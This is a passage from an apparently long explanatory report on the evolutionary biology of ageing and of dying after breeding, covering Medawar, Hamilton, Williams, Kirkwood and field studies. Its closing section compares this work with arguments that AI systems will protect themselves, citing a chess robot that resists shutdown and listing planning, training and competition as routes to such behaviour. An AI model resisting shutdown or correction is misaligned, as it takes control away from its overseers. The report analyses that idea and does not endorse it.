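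Williams (1957), in *Pleiotropy, Natural Selection, and the Evolution of Senescence*, rejects the comparison between an aging body and a car wearing out. A car consists of the same metal throughout its life, but an animal constantly replaces its own materials. Williams thought it remarkable that an animal able to build itself cannot do the apparently much simpler job of maintaining what it has built. Human skin and teeth both wear down, but people replace worn skin and not worn adult teeth, so the lack of replacement needs explaining rather than the wear.

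### Death for the good of the species

The German biologist August Weismann offered the first detailed evolutionary explanation in an 1881 lecture. No animal repairs every injury perfectly, so damage builds up. Weismann thought that worn-out individuals harm the species by taking the places of sound ones. He concluded that selection had limited animals' lifespans, possibly by limiting how often their cells can divide.

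The biologist Peter Medawar objected that Weismann had assumed the ageing he set out to explain. If old animals are already worn out, they are already ageing, and the theory can explain at most why they age faster. Selection between individuals should also remove a death mechanism. A mutant without it would live longer and leave more offspring, while the crowding it caused would mostly harm others, so its descendants should take over. Selection between groups could in principle prevent this, but it is normally much weaker. According to *Medawar and Hamilton on the selective forces in the evolution of ageing* (Giaimo, 2021), Weismann stopped relying on the good of the species in his later writings.

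Williams added that hardly any wild animals live long enough for such a mechanism to kill them. This objection has weakened because field biologists have since found ageing in wild populations of many species. Kowald and Kirkwood (2016), in *Can aging be programmed?*, concede this and examine the arguments of biologists who still think selection favoured ageing for its own sake.

Vladimir Skulachev proposes that ageing clears away ancestors to make room for offspring with useful new traits. But most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so the offspring are not better on average. And in a population that doesn't age, the animals that have survived longest tend to have better genes than the rest, so killing them would slow adaptation.

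Theodore Goldsmith argues that shorter lives speed up evolution because sexual reproduction then produces more combinations of genes in a given time. He made only a verbal argument, so Kowald and Kirkwood simulated it. Individuals lived on a 250-by-250 grid, mated with neighbours, and inherited a maximum lifespan that changed slightly at each birth. Every hundred years the simulation reversed which genes were good for fertility, to give fast-evolving populations their best chance. They started populations with maximum lifespans of 20, 50 and 100 years. The maximum rose in all three over 50,000 years, and no setting they tried made it fall.

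A simulation can refute only the version of an idea that someone has coded, and Kirkwood proposed a rival theory. Still, Kowald and Kirkwood published their code, and they report serious faults in every model of programmed ageing they examined. A defender of programmed ageing now needs to show why mutants that don't age wouldn't spread through a population of ageing individuals.

### Why selection weakens with age

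Medawar's own explanation begins with a stock of test tubes that never deteriorate but occasionally break, and an experimenter who replaces the broken ones. A ten-year-old tube is as good as a new one, but there are fewer old tubes because they have had more time to break. If the tubes could reproduce, the older age groups would contribute less to later generations simply because they were smaller.

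Suppose that an animal has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each year, whatever its age, and breeds equally well every year from age 1. Suppose also that the population stays the same size. An animal that reaches age 1 can expect

$$1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots = 5$$

breeding seasons. A mutation that kills its carriers just after they breed at age 15 takes away every later season, but only 3.5 per cent of the expected total, because few animals would have lived that long anyway.

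Selection removes such a mutation slowly, while new copies keep arising. For a dominant mutation, the two processes balance when its share of the gene copies is roughly the mutation rate divided by the loss of fitness. With an invented mutation rate of one in 100,000, the results are:

| When the mutation kills | Expected offspring lost | Share of gene copies at balance |
|---|---|---|
| Before first breeding | 100% | 1 in 100,000 |
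| After breeding at age 5 | 33% | 1 in 33,000 |
| After breeding at age 15 | 3.5% | 1 in 3,500 |
| After breeding at age 30 | 0.12% | 1 in 120 |

If a hundred different genes could mutate to kill after age 30, about four animals in five would carry at least one such mutation. The mutation accumulation theory attributes aging to the build-up of harmful mutations that act late in life. Medawar's human example was Huntington's disease, an inherited disorder that usually appears after age 30 and kills within about 20 years.

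W. D. Hamilton put the argument into general mathematical form in 1966. Let *l*(*x*) be the chance of surviving from birth to age *x*, *b*(*x*) the rate of producing offspring at that age, and *r* the growth rate of the population. Hamilton used *r* as his measure of fitness and worked out how much it falls if the risk of death rises slightly at age *a*. The fall is proportional to

$$H(a) = \int_a^\infty l(x)\,b(x)\,e^{-rx}\,dx$$

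This is the share of a newborn's expected reproduction that comes after age *a*. The factor $e^{-rx}$ discounts later offspring because each one makes up a smaller share of a growing population. Until the age of first breeding, *H* equals 1, so selection against death is as strong at the end of childhood as at the start. After that, *H* falls towards zero.

*H* differs from reproductive value, the currency of the vole model. At age *a*, an individual's expected future offspring, relative to a newborn's, are

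$$v(a) = \frac{e^{ra}}{l(a)}\int_a^\infty l(x)\,b(x)\,e^{-rx}\,dx$$

Dividing by *l*(*a*) assumes that the individual has reached age *a*. In the 80 per cent example, an animal about to breed can expect five more seasons whether it is 1 or 15, so its reproductive value never falls, and an old animal has as much to gain from staying alive as a young one. Selection for survival still weakens with age, because a newborn is much less likely to reach 15 than to reach 1.

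### Genes that help early and harm late

Williams thought it was not enough to say that selection fails to remove harmful genes. The zoologist Alex Comfort had argued that ageing doesn't matter to selection, since almost no wild animals become senile. Williams replied that athletic records and death rates show people declining in their thirties, an age that must have mattered to human evolution. If selection opposes this decline, something must be counteracting that selection.

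He proposed that selection itself causes aging by acting on genes with more than one effect. For example, a gene might help harden a growing animal's bones but later harden its arteries. Biologists call this combination of early benefit and later harm antagonistic pleiotropy.

In the 80 per cent example, suppose that a gene raises its carriers' breeding in the first year by 20 per cent but kills them after they breed at age 15. The first year makes up a fifth of expected lifetime breeding, so the carriers gain 4 per cent of that total from the early increase and lose 3.5 per cent by dying at 15. Their expected breeding rises from 5 seasons' worth to 5.02. Unless chance eliminates the gene while it is rare, it will spread until every animal that reaches 15 dies at that age.

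Williams also noticed that the process reinforces itself. Before this gene spread, a second gene that killed after age 14 would have reduced expected breeding by 4.4 per cent. Once no animal lives past 15, the second gene removes only one season and reduces expected breeding by just 0.9 per cent, so it can spread with a much smaller benefit in youth. But selection also favours any gene that delays or softens the harm. Williams thought that each species' rate of ageing reflects the balance between these two pressures.

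On this account, ageing is a by-product of genes that selection favoured for other reasons. *The hyperfunction theory* (2022) reviews the related idea that processes useful for growth continue after they are needed and cause disease in later life. Its supporters call ageing "programmatic", but unlike Weismann, they don't claim that selection favoured the decline.

Thomas Kirkwood's disposable soma theory, from 1977, holds that organisms age because energy used to repair the cells of the soma (the body, as opposed to the eggs or sperm) is not available for growth or breeding. An owl will probably eat a mouse within a year or two, so the mouse would gain little from a body that could last for centuries. In Kirkwood's models, the amount of repair that maximises fitness is always less than the amount that would prevent ageing. Gavrilov and Gavrilova (2002), in *Evolutionary Theories of Aging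 and Longevity*, treat the theory as a special case of Williams's.

The theory also answers Goldsmith's argument that only an ageing programme could make selection favour one particular lifespan and adjust it to conditions. Many animals, for example, live longer when they are short of food. Kowald and Kirkwood calculated an example in which the best average lifespan was 8.68 years. An animal that put more energy into repair would live longer but breed less, so selection would bring the lifespan back down. A temporary food shortage could also change the best division of energy between repair and breeding.

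These theories can all be true of different genes, but they differ on whether ageing is optimal. If Williams and Kirkwood are right, an ageing body can be part of the best life history available to the animal. Medawar's late-acting mutations don't benefit the animal at any age, and persist because selection against them is too weak to remove them.

### Flies, opossums and guppies

If selection weakens with age because few animals survive to breed late, then breeding only from older animals should slow ageing over generations. Michael Rose tested this with fruit flies in the early 1980s. He bred five populations from eggs laid by flies about two weeks old, and another five from eggs laid by much older flies, eventually up to ten weeks old. In the second group, a fly that died or became infertile early left no descendants. After fifteen generations, females from the late-bred populations lived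 over a quarter longer on average than those from the early-bred populations.

They also laid fewer eggs when young, as Williams had predicted, but in later work from Rose's laboratory, the long-lived flies had lower early fertility only under some of the conditions in which researchers counted the eggs. The change in lifespan is more reliable, and *Hamilton's Forces of Natural Selection After Forty Years* (Rose, Rauser and colleagues, 2007) reports that experimenters can readily speed up ageing as well as slow it down.

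Williams's best-known prediction is that species with higher adult death rates should age faster. He pointed out that birds, which can fly away from danger, live longer than mammals of similar size. In a list of the greatest recorded ages for 45 kinds of bird, the only two flightless ones, the ostrich and the emu, were among the four shortest-lived, even though large animals usually live longer. He expected bats to live long too, but the best record he had was seven years. Researchers have since recaptured a Brandt's bat, a species that weighs about 7 grams, 41 years after it was ringed.

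But bats and birds differ from other animals in many ways besides their death rates, and all bats inherited flight from a common ancestor. Comparing populations of one species avoids much of this problem. In 1993 Steven Austad compared Virginia opossums on the mainland of the south-eastern United States with those on Sapelo Island, off Georgia, which the sea had cut off for four or five thousand years. The island had few of the predators that kill mainland opossums. Austad tracked females with radio collars and found that those on the island lived about a quarter longer on average. Their litters had fewer than six young, compared with more than seven on the mainland.

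Fewer predators would lengthen lives even if the opossums aged at the same rate. Austad therefore also tested the collagen fibres in their tails, which change with age, and found slower change in the island animals. This makes slower ageing the likelier explanation. But he studied only one island, and its opossums may have differed from the mainland ones in diet or through genetic drift.

David Reznick and colleagues ran a better-designed study with guppies from the mountain streams of Trinidad. Below certain waterfalls, guppies live with fish that often eat the adults. Above the falls, the only predator is a small fish that occasionally eats young guppies. Genetic evidence suggests that guppies adapted to these conditions independently in different rivers. The researchers took fish from a dangerous and a safe site on each of two rivers and raised their grandchildren individually in tanks,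 so that differences between the populations would probably be genetic. They used 30 pairs of sisters from each site and gave one sister in each pair about two and a half times as much food as the other. Of the 240 fish, 226 provided usable records.

Guppies from the dangerous sites matured earlier and had more young, as expected. Williams predicted that they would also age faster, but *The Evolution of Senescence and Post-Reproductive Lifespan in Guppies (Poecilia reticulata)* (Reznick, Bryant and Holmes, 2005) reports that in both rivers they had lower death rates throughout life, lived longer and kept breeding to a later age. Only swimming performance fit his prediction. It declined earlier in fish from the dangerous sites, according to *Effect of extrinsic mortality on the evolution of senescence in guppies* (Reznick, Bryant and colleagues, 2004).

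### When danger should speed up ageing

The guppies are not the only exception. *The shaping of senescence in the wild* (Paul Williams, Day and colleagues, 2006) describes the evidence for the prediction as mixed, and *Extrinsic Mortality Can Shape Life-History Traits, Including Senescence* (Dańko, Burger and colleagues, 2018) also finds both support and contradiction.

One problem is that the prediction doesn't follow from Hamilton's mathematics alone. Suppose a new predator adds the same risk of death, δ per year, at every age. The chance of reaching age *x* is multiplied by $e^{-\delta x}$. But the population's growth rate, *r*, also falls by δ, so the factor $e^{-rx}$ is multiplied by $e^{\delta x}$. The two changes cancel, so *H*(*a*) doesn't change. Fewer animals reach old age, but each late offspring makes up a larger share of the population than before because the population is growing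 more slowly.

If a population survives the predator, something else must change to stop its decline. *Extrinsic mortality and senescence* (de Vries, Galipaud and Kokko, 2023) compared ten ways in which crowding might limit a population. More danger favours fast lives, as Williams thought, if crowding mainly reduces the number of young that are born or find a place, but it favours slow lives if crowding mainly kills older animals.

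In the 80 per cent example, a predator might lower yearly survival to 60 per cent. Dying after age 15 then reduces expected breeding by only 0.05 per cent if more young survive to fill the gaps, but the reduction remains 3.5 per cent if the population shrinks instead.

Which animals die also matters. In 2012 Hwei-yen Chen and Alexei Maklakov reported that roundworms evolved shorter lives when the researchers killed many of them at random, but longer lives when heat killed mainly the weaker ones. Predators that catch slow guppies might likewise select for longer lives. But the guppies from the dangerous sites lost their swimming ability sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if predators had selected for guppies that keep swimming well as they age. Extra food for the survivors may be a better explanation, though the tank experiment could not show how crowding affects guppies in the streams.

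*Ageing selected for its own sake* (Mitteldorf, 2004) argues that experimental results are surprisingly far from what the theories of Medawar and Williams predict, and that ageing may be an adaptation after all. Those predictions did fail, but that is weak evidence that ageing is an adaptation, because the models of de Vries and colleagues predict that danger will sometimes slow ageing without assuming that ageing is beneficial. The failures do show that biologists can't tell how fast an animal will age just from how dangerous its life is.

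### Species that hardly age

Death rates do not rise with age in every species, although Hamilton thought his equations made ageing inevitable. In 2014 Owen Jones and colleagues compared death rates and fertility at different ages in 46 species, including mammals, other vertebrates, invertebrates, plants and a green alga. The 2026 review *Aging is not a disease* summarises their findings, reporting that the death rate rises with age in many of the species, stays constant in several and falls in others. Some species become more fertile with age. In the laboratory, the death rate of *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish, was so low and steady that the researchers estimated one in twenty would still be alive after 1,400 years.

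To compare species with such different lifespans, the researchers followed each from maturity until 95 per cent of the adults had died, and compared the death rate at that point with the average over the whole period. *Perspectives of Homo sapiens lifespan extension* objects that this method put the great tit next to *Hydra* among the species that don't age. So many great tits die young from other causes that 95 per cent are dead before ageing has much effect. The criticism is fair, especially since long-term records from Wytham Woods show that older great tits breed less successfully. The article also treats it as absurd that long-lived Japanese and Swedish women came out as ageing most sharply. But that result may be correct, because the measure describes how steeply the risk of death rises, and that risk can stay low for decades and then rise fast.

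The great tit is therefore a doubtful case, but *Hydra* is a strong one, and Williams's theory may account for it. He expected ageing only in organisms with a body that they do not pass on to their offspring. *Hydra* reproduces by budding and constantly renews its tissues from dividing cells, so it is hard to distinguish parent from offspring. A 1930 experiment by Tracy Sonneborn illustrates the idea with a flatworm that splits into a large head end and a small tail end. When he saved only the tail ends, which had to grow most of a new body each time, most of the lines continued for long periods without signs of decline. The lines of head ends, which kept their old tissues, all died out.

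Williams also expected slow ageing in animals that become more fertile as they grow. An old carp may lay ten times as many eggs as a newly mature one. If fertility in the 80 per cent example rose by 20 per cent each year, animals that died after age 15 would lose 54 per cent of their expected breeding instead of 3.5 per cent, so selection against late death would be far stronger.

Hamilton's conclusion also depends on how one measures selection. He considered mutations that add a fixed amount to the risk of death. A mutation that instead raises the existing risk by a tenth does more harm at ages when the risk is already high, so selection against it need not weaken steadily with age. In *Senescence*, Roper, Capdevila and Salguero-Gómez (2021) explore when selection might not decline with age. Biologists have had to give up the claim that ageing is inevitable, but they have kept the narrower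 claim that selection often weakens with age.

### Evidence from human genes

Williams could name hardly any genes of the kind his theory needed. Long and Zhang (2023), in *Evidence for the role of selection for reproductively advantageous alleles*, looked for them in 276,406 people in the UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and health records. They started with 583 gene variants linked to reproduction, for example to the age at which people first have sex or women have their first child. Of these, 123 also affected the chance of surviving to 76. The version that favoured reproduction shortened life in 98 cases and lengthened it in 25. Random sets of 583 variants with similar frequencies contained on average 13 of one kind and 12 of the other.

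The researchers ranked people by their genetic tendency to have a first child early. The chance of surviving from age 40 to 76 was 80.0 per cent in the top third and 83.9 per cent in the bottom third. This difference was not simply due to the strain of raising more children, because similar differences appeared among people with the same number of children.

Long and Zhang also checked whether these variants were spreading. Among people born between 1940 and 1969, the version that favoured reproduction became significantly more common at 12 of the 98 variants and less common at 2. Six of these changes, all increases, remained after a further check for random drift. *Early menarche and childbirth accelerate aging-related outcomes and age-related diseases* (Xiang, Tanwar and colleagues, 2025) also presents a link between early reproduction and faster ageing as evidence for antagonistic pleiotropy.

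This is good evidence that many gene variants in modern Britain favour reproduction and shorten life, but weaker evidence about why people evolved to age. Long and Zhang mention that a variant that shortens people's education might lead to both earlier children and a shorter life, which could hardly have happened among early humans. Their volunteers were also at least 40 when they joined, so the study mostly measured deaths after the reproductive years, when mutations of Medawar's kind would be common too.

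### How Williams's predictions fared

Williams derived nine predictions from his theory. Sixty years later, Gaillard and Lemaître (2017) reviewed them in *The Williams’ legacy* and judged six mostly supported, at least under some conditions. The three they judged unsupported all concern the timing of ageing.

There is fairly good evidence for the prediction that lengthening life reduces vigour in youth. Austad and Hoffman (2018), in *Is antagonistic pleiotropy ubiquitous in aging biology?*, report that altering any of hundreds of known genes can lengthen life in the laboratory, and that trade-offs with fitness early in life are common and perhaps universal. For example, mutations in the *daf-2* gene can double the lifespan of the roundworm *C. elegans*, but the mutant worms produce fewer young early in life.

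Williams also predicted that animals would die at or soon after the end of their ability to breed, because selection would not favour keeping a sterile body alive. *Reproductive Aging in Caenorhabditis elegans* says that studies of this worm and many other species clearly contradict him. About 60 per cent of Reznick's guppies outlived their ability to breed, although guppies don't care for their young, and guppies from dangerous and safe sites lived equally long after they stopped breeding. The guppy evidence is weaker than it looks, because the fish lived in tanks without predators, and Williams had already attributed the long sterile old age of laboratory rats to their protected lives.

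He treated menopause as a separate case. A woman in her late forties might leave more descendants by caring for the children she has than by risking another pregnancy. Records from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finland and Canada fit a version of this idea that includes grandchildren. Women with a living mother raised more children, but only if she lived in the same town.

Finally, Williams expected all the systems of the body to decline together, because selection would act most strongly against whichever one failed first. The guppies from the dangerous sites, which lost their swimming ability early but bred until late, don't fit this prediction well. He also declared that a few physiological causes could not possibly explain ageing, which ruled out any "fountain of youth". The *daf-2* worms give reason to doubt that claim, though not necessarily his theory, since a single gene may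 affect the decline of many systems at once.

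## Why do some organisms die in order to reproduce?

Some organisms breed once and then die, which biologists call semelparity. By Hamilton's measure, selection for survival falls to zero once an animal finishes breeding, unless it still cares for its young. This explains why a salmon has little protection against dying after its only spawning, but not why it spawns only once. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez (2026), in *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals*, count about 5,000 semelparous species among the roughly one million named animal species. Semelparity is much more common among plants.

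### Salmon, antechinuses and agaves

Sockeye salmon swim from the sea up rivers to spawn. On the way, their testes or ovaries grow much larger, and the males develop hooked jaws and humped backs. Gems, Kern and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reproductive Suicide* that hormones from the gonads raise the level of corticosteroids, stress hormones that turn body tissue into fuel but also weaken the immune system. A male uses up nearly all his fat and a third of his protein. The liver, kidneys, heart and gut deteriorate, and the fish dies a week or two after spawning.

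Antechinuses are mouse-like Australian marsupials, and only the males die this way. At about 11 months old, the males stop eating and spend a few days mating, for up to 14 hours at a time. High levels of stress hormones normally stop the body from making more, but in these males that feedback fails. Within about three weeks every male in the population is dead, whether or not he found a mate. Many die of infections or internal bleeding. Females can live for two years and breed twice.

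Agaves, or century plants, typically grow for 10 to 30 years, flower once on a huge scale and die soon afterwards. Many plants that flower only once break down their own tissues to supply their seeds. In wheat and rice, up to 90 per cent of the nitrogen in the grain comes from the rest of the dying plant.

Researchers can often prevent these deaths by removing the organs that trigger them. Castrated sockeye salmon lived up to 8.5 years, compared with 4.8 for intact fish. In 1977 Jerome Wodinsky removed the optic glands, which work somewhat like our pituitary, from female octopuses that were guarding eggs and had stopped eating. According to *Multiple optic gland signaling pathways implicated*, the females abandoned their eggs, began to eat and gained weight, and some mated again. The longest-lived survived 277 days after she began laying, compared with 51 days for untreated females. None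 produced another clutch. In species that breed repeatedly, removing the gonads usually has a much smaller effect on lifespan.

So the octopuses were not simply worn out, and neither are male antechinuses, which can live for three years or more if caught before the mating season. But the experiments don't show that selection favoured death itself. Death looks like a by-product of the enormous effort these animals put into reproducing. The stress hormones provide energy for that effort, and an octopus that goes off to feed leaves her eggs unguarded. Castrated salmon live longer, but selection can't favour this because they leave no offspring.

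### Cole's paradox

An annual plant that leaves 100 offspring adds as many individuals to the next year's population as a plant that leaves 99 and survives. In 1954 the ecologist Lamont Cole therefore concluded that an annual species would gain no more from becoming perennial than from adding one individual to its average litter. Producing one more seed seems much easier than surviving the winter, so by this reasoning nearly every species should breed once and die. *Between semelparity and iteroparity* (Hughes, 2017) points out that repeated breeding is in fact more common.

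Charnov and Schaffer (1973), in *Life history consequences of natural selection*, resolved the paradox by counting deaths. Cole's comparison treats a newborn as equal to an adult, but most newborns die before they can breed. Let *c* be the chance that a newborn survives to breed the next year, and *P* the chance that an adult survives to breed again. If an organism that breeds once has $B_1$ offspring, and one that breeds every year has $B_2$ each time, then the first type multiplies by $cB_1$ a year and the second by $cB_2 + P$. Breeding once wins when

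$$B_1 - B_2 > \frac{P}{c}$$

Cole's result is the special case in which no young die and adults that breed repeatedly never die, so *P* and *c* both equal 1. Suppose instead that one newborn in a hundred survives. If half the adults would survive to breed again, an organism that breeds once needs more than 50 extra offspring to leave more descendants than one that breeds repeatedly. If only 2 per cent of adults would survive, it needs more than two. An adult's survival is useful in both cases, but in the second case an organism does better to die if doing so lets it produce three extra offspring.

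In this condition, *P* is the survival of adults that hold back enough to have a chance of breeding again, not of adults that have spent everything on reproduction, whose survival is zero by definition.

The condition also assumes that nothing limits the population and that every year is alike. Bad years that kill all the young favour repeated breeding, because parents that survive can try again. Later models that include crowding and movement between places give less straightforward answers, and in one of them breeding once and breeding repeatedly can persist in the same environment.

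### Adults with little chance of a second season

Pacific salmon may breed only once because their swim upriver is so long that few adults would survive to make it again. In 2002 Bernard Crespi and Rebecca Teo compared 12 species of the salmon family that migrate from the sea with seven freshwater populations. The freshwater fish, which travel only short distances to spawn, bred repeatedly and had smaller bodies and eggs. The fish that made long, dangerous journeys and then died had the largest bodies and eggs. We would expect this if a female with little chance of a second journey puts all her energy into the first.

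Programmed death evolved only once among female salmon, so the comparison includes fewer independent cases than it seems to. Conger eels provide a separate case within a single species. The males live permanently in the deep ocean and breed repeatedly, while the females migrate there from shallower water, spawn once and die.

Desert wood rats in Death Valley provided a more exact test. Larger females have more young, but in very hot summers they die after raising their litters. Felisa Smith and Eric Charnov calculated that a female who stayed small enough to survive would produce fewer young over two seasons than a large one would in one. Females bred once in the hot years and repeatedly in the cooler ones. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez found three studies that tested this explanation by comparing populations or sexes, and only the wood rat study modelled death rates before and after breeding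 to see whether they crossed the threshold.

The mites, flies and beetles that Gould and Lewontin described, whose young eat them from inside, also have little to gain from surviving, because they might soon have no fungus left to feed on. Their rapid life cycle suits this short-lived food supply and has evolved at least three times. If a mother produces ten daughters in five days and each of them does the same, she has 100 granddaughters by the tenth day. A female that took ten days to mature would need 100 daughters to keep up.

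In other species, the young gain directly from eating their mother. Young hump earwigs survive poorly if they can't eat her. A female black lace-weaver spider leaves the most descendants if her first brood eats both her and the eggs she hasn't laid. In these species, the mother's body is part of what she provides for her young, so her death isn't just a side effect of breeding.

### When half an effort is the worst choice

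Danger to adults is a poor explanation for the deaths of male antechinuses, because females live in the same forests and can survive to breed again. In the 1970s, William Schaffer and Madhav Gadgil helped develop a different kind of model, based on how the benefit of breeding changes as an animal puts more effort into it. This kind of model doesn't require adults to face any special danger.

In the following invented example, effort put into breeding ranges from 0 to 1. An animal that makes no effort has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the year, and this chance falls in a straight line to zero at full effort. Full effort produces one offspring that survives to breed. With diminishing returns, the expected number of such offspring is the square root of effort, and with accelerating returns, it is the square of effort. Each total is the animal's chance of survival plus its expected number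 of such offspring.

| Share of full effort | Chance of survival | Total with diminishing returns | Total with accelerating returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Half | 0.4 | 1.11 | 0.65 |
| Full | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An animal does best to put everything into reproducing and die when each additional unit of effort brings a larger return than the last, because a partial effort is then worse than none. If returns diminish instead, it does best to hold some effort back.

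Competition between males might produce accelerating returns if a male who tries only moderately hard loses most of the eggs to rivals. *Sperm competition drives the evolution of suicidal reproduction in mammals* (Fisher, Dickman and colleagues, 2013) compared 52 species of insect-eating marsupials. Where insect numbers peaked at a predictable time of year, females had shorter breeding seasons, which let them match their greatest need for food to the peak. The shorter seasons intensified competition between males, who invested more energy in mating and were less likely to survive it. Among species in which few or no males survived, those with no survivors had shorter mating seasons and larger testes for their body size.

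Predictable insects can't be the whole explanation, because females of the species in which all males die often ovulate on the same dates every year, while the timing of the insects varies more. Fisher and colleagues think that females have intensified competition among males by mating with several of them within a very short period. In an earlier experiment, females that mated with several males had more surviving young, because the males with the most competitive sperm fathered the young that survived best.

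The comparison of species is mostly correlational and doesn't establish which change came first. Young, of the University of California, Davis, told National Geographic (2013) that the results could also support the theory that males already had little chance of surviving and evolved suicidal mating as a result. The females' survival counts against that theory. But Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez know of no thorough test in animals of the models that depend on accelerating returns, and say that the only claimed examples are plants. In 1979 William and Valentine Schaffer reported that pollinators preferred the taller flower stalks in agaves that flower once, but not in related plants that flower repeatedly. Such a preference could make a very large stalk worth more than several smaller ones.

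Biologists have more directly measured the benefits of dying for male Australian redback spiders. During mating, the male twists his abdomen onto the female's fangs, and in 65 per cent of matings she eats him. *Sexual selection for male sacrifice in the Australian redback spider* (Andrade, 1996) found that males that were eaten copulated for about 25 minutes, compared with 11 for males that survived, and fertilised more eggs. Their mates were also more likely to reject the next suitor.

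A male that escapes might make up the difference by mating again. *Risky mate search and male self-sacrifice in redback spiders* (Andrade, 2003) therefore examines how often males find females in the wild. More than 80 per cent died without finding one. If four out of five males die in each search, a male that survives his first mating can expect 0.25 more matings (0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 and so on). Sacrifice then increases his total expected success if it raises his success in the present mating by more than a quarter. Andrade calculated that the benefits she had already documented were large enough to favour sacrifice.

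Other researchers had reported that males are effectively sterile after one mating, in which case they would lose no future offspring by dying. Andrade showed that selection would favor sacrifice even if males stayed fertile for life. Jutta Schneider and Lutz Fromhage still doubt that scarce mates explain male sacrifice in spiders, because males of these species compete intensely to protect their paternity, which suggests that rivals do reach the same female. Mates could be scarce and competition still intense if many males set out for each available female, so that most die on the way but several reach her.

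### Dying for relatives

When a worker honeybee stings a mammal, her barbed sting lodges in its skin and tears out of her abdomen as she pulls away. She dies, while the venom sac keeps pumping venom. She usually has no offspring of her own, so dying can't make her more successful at breeding.

Hamilton explained such behaviour in 1964 with the idea of inclusive fitness, which takes in effects on relatives' reproduction. A gene that leads an animal to help a relative can spread because the relative may carry a copy of the same gene. In the simplest version, selection favours the help when

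$$rb > c$$

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has, and *r* is how closely the two are related. In most animals, *r* is one half for full siblings. If an animal could expect two more offspring, selection would therefore favor its dying to help its full siblings only if they had more than four extra offspring as a result.

The worker bee gives up few offspring, if any, when she stings, but the colony loses the work she would have done. Her work and her sting both mostly benefit the queen's young, so we can compare them directly. Suppose that a successful raid by a bear would destroy 5,000 young, and that one sting reduces the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point. The sting then saves five young on average, which is a net gain if the worker would have added fewer than five by staying alive.

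Some ants in South-East Asia burst by contracting their abdomens, covering an attacker in sticky, irritating fluid. Workers of the South American termite *Neocapritermes taracua* also burst, releasing a toxic liquid. Jan Šobotník and colleagues reported in 2012 that these workers build up the ingredients in pouches on their backs as they age, and that older workers burst more readily. Older workers also have more worn jaws, so they are probably less useful to the colony alive. It would be hard to explain the opposite pattern, in which young, efficient workers burst first, by inclusive fitness.

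Some biologists have similarly suggested that male antechinuses die to leave more food for their young. Fisher and colleagues reject this and attribute the deaths to competition between males. Fisher told National Geographic that males usually live outside the females' home ranges, so they are unlikely to compete with their own young for food. This is hard to reconcile with the 2026 review, in which she and Salguero‐Gómez write that males and females share home ranges and nests. A better objection to the food explanation is that females mate with several males, so much of the food a dead male leaves would go to other males' young.

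### Does a theory that predicts both outcomes predict anything?

Selection can favour both an animal that flees from danger and a male spider that puts himself in his mate's jaws. The worry about untestable stories applies here too, because if biologists could explain either behaviour equally well after seeing it, neither would support the theory. Someone who observes a suicidal animal and infers that the benefits must have been large has only restated the assumption that selection favours behaviour that increases fitness.

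Biologists can test the theory by measuring the benefits of each habit independently of which one a species has. Suppose a biologist studies ten unrelated species, five of which breed only once, and uses death rates and offspring numbers to predict which five. A random guess would have a 1 in 252 chance of naming all five correctly. A match between each species' habit and its measured circumstances would therefore be evidence for the theory, whereas the existence of both habits is not.

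Andrade's fieldwork could have counted against the adaptive explanation of male sacrifice. If surviving males had typically found three more females, sacrifice would have increased a male's total reproductive success only if it roughly quadrupled his success in his present mating. Smith and Charnov's explanation would also have failed if small wood rats had produced more young over two hot summers than large ones did in one. In antechinuses, one version of the theory did fail, because the dangers that adults face can't explain why only males die.

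Biologists then turned to accelerating returns, which looks rather like the practice of replacing each failed adaptive story with another. But the new explanation does make its own prediction, that a male antechinus that puts slightly less effort into mating should father disproportionately fewer young. The evidence so far shows that males compete intensely and die from it, but not that the returns accelerate. Until someone measures the returns, the explanation for male antechinuses is less secure than the one for wood rats.

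When every adult of a species dies after breeding, researchers also can't observe how long an adult would have survived if it had put less effort into breeding. A castrated salmon's lifespan doesn't show this, because the fish also avoids the effort of producing eggs or sperm. Researchers usually study close relatives or other populations that still breed more than once, but Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez found group-wide comparisons of this kind only for marsupials, salmon and their relatives, earwigs, and spiders. None of the studies set out to test all the main predictions of the competing models.

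They also report that, for 96 per cent of the semelparous species with a proposed explanation, researchers attribute the habit to a high risk of death after breeding. That figure is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because about 930 of the species are octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, to which biologists have applied a single hypothesis, that the group's ancestors became easier prey when they evolved soft bodies. Among the other 87 species, researchers proposed a high risk of death for 47, or 54 per cent. Nobody has tested most of these proposals across related species.

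Octopuses might instead breed once because their ancestors did and they can no longer do otherwise. George Williams suspected that programmed death after a single breeding couldn't be reversed, but some lineages have reversed it. Female octopuses can't regrow their ovaries, but *Octopus chierchiae*, whose ancestors bred once, now matures its eggs in batches and lays them at different times. Males of one golden orb-web spider species, whose ancestors mated once and died, still stop making sperm when they mature, but they ration their supply among up to four females. If survival after breeding explains why some lineages returned to repeated breeding, it should be higher in those lineages than in their relatives that still breed once. Nobody has yet made that comparison for octopuses.

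## Do the arguments for convergent AI drives resemble adaptationism?

In Omohundro's example, a chess robot resists shutdown because it reasons that it can't win games once it is off. A male redback spider twists his abdomen onto a female's fangs because males that did so left more offspring, not because he reasons about the outcome. Writers on AI have used both kinds of explanation, reasoning and selection, to predict that AI systems will protect themselves. The way developers train these systems suggests a third kind.

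An AI system could come to protect itself through *planning*, if it concludes that survival serves its goal. *Training*, in which developers adjust a system until it scores well at some task, could reward behaviour that includes self-protection. And *competition* among AI systems could favour those that protect themselves, if they last longer and leave more copies. Fitness, variation and constraint have rough counterparts in each case:

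| | Fitness | Variation | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | How well the agent expects a plan to serve its goals | The plans it considers | Plans it can't think of or carry out |
| Training | The reward or score | Changes to the system's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour | Behaviour that the system's design or its training tasks make hard to learn |
| Competition | How widely a system spreads | Differences between systems | Designs that nobody can build or copy |

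The comparison between competition and natural selection comes from the literature, and so does the idea that training selects among parameters. The rest of the table, including everything under "constraint", is this report's interpretation. Researchers who study the planning argument mostly use decision theory and don't mention biology.

### When resisting shutdown pays

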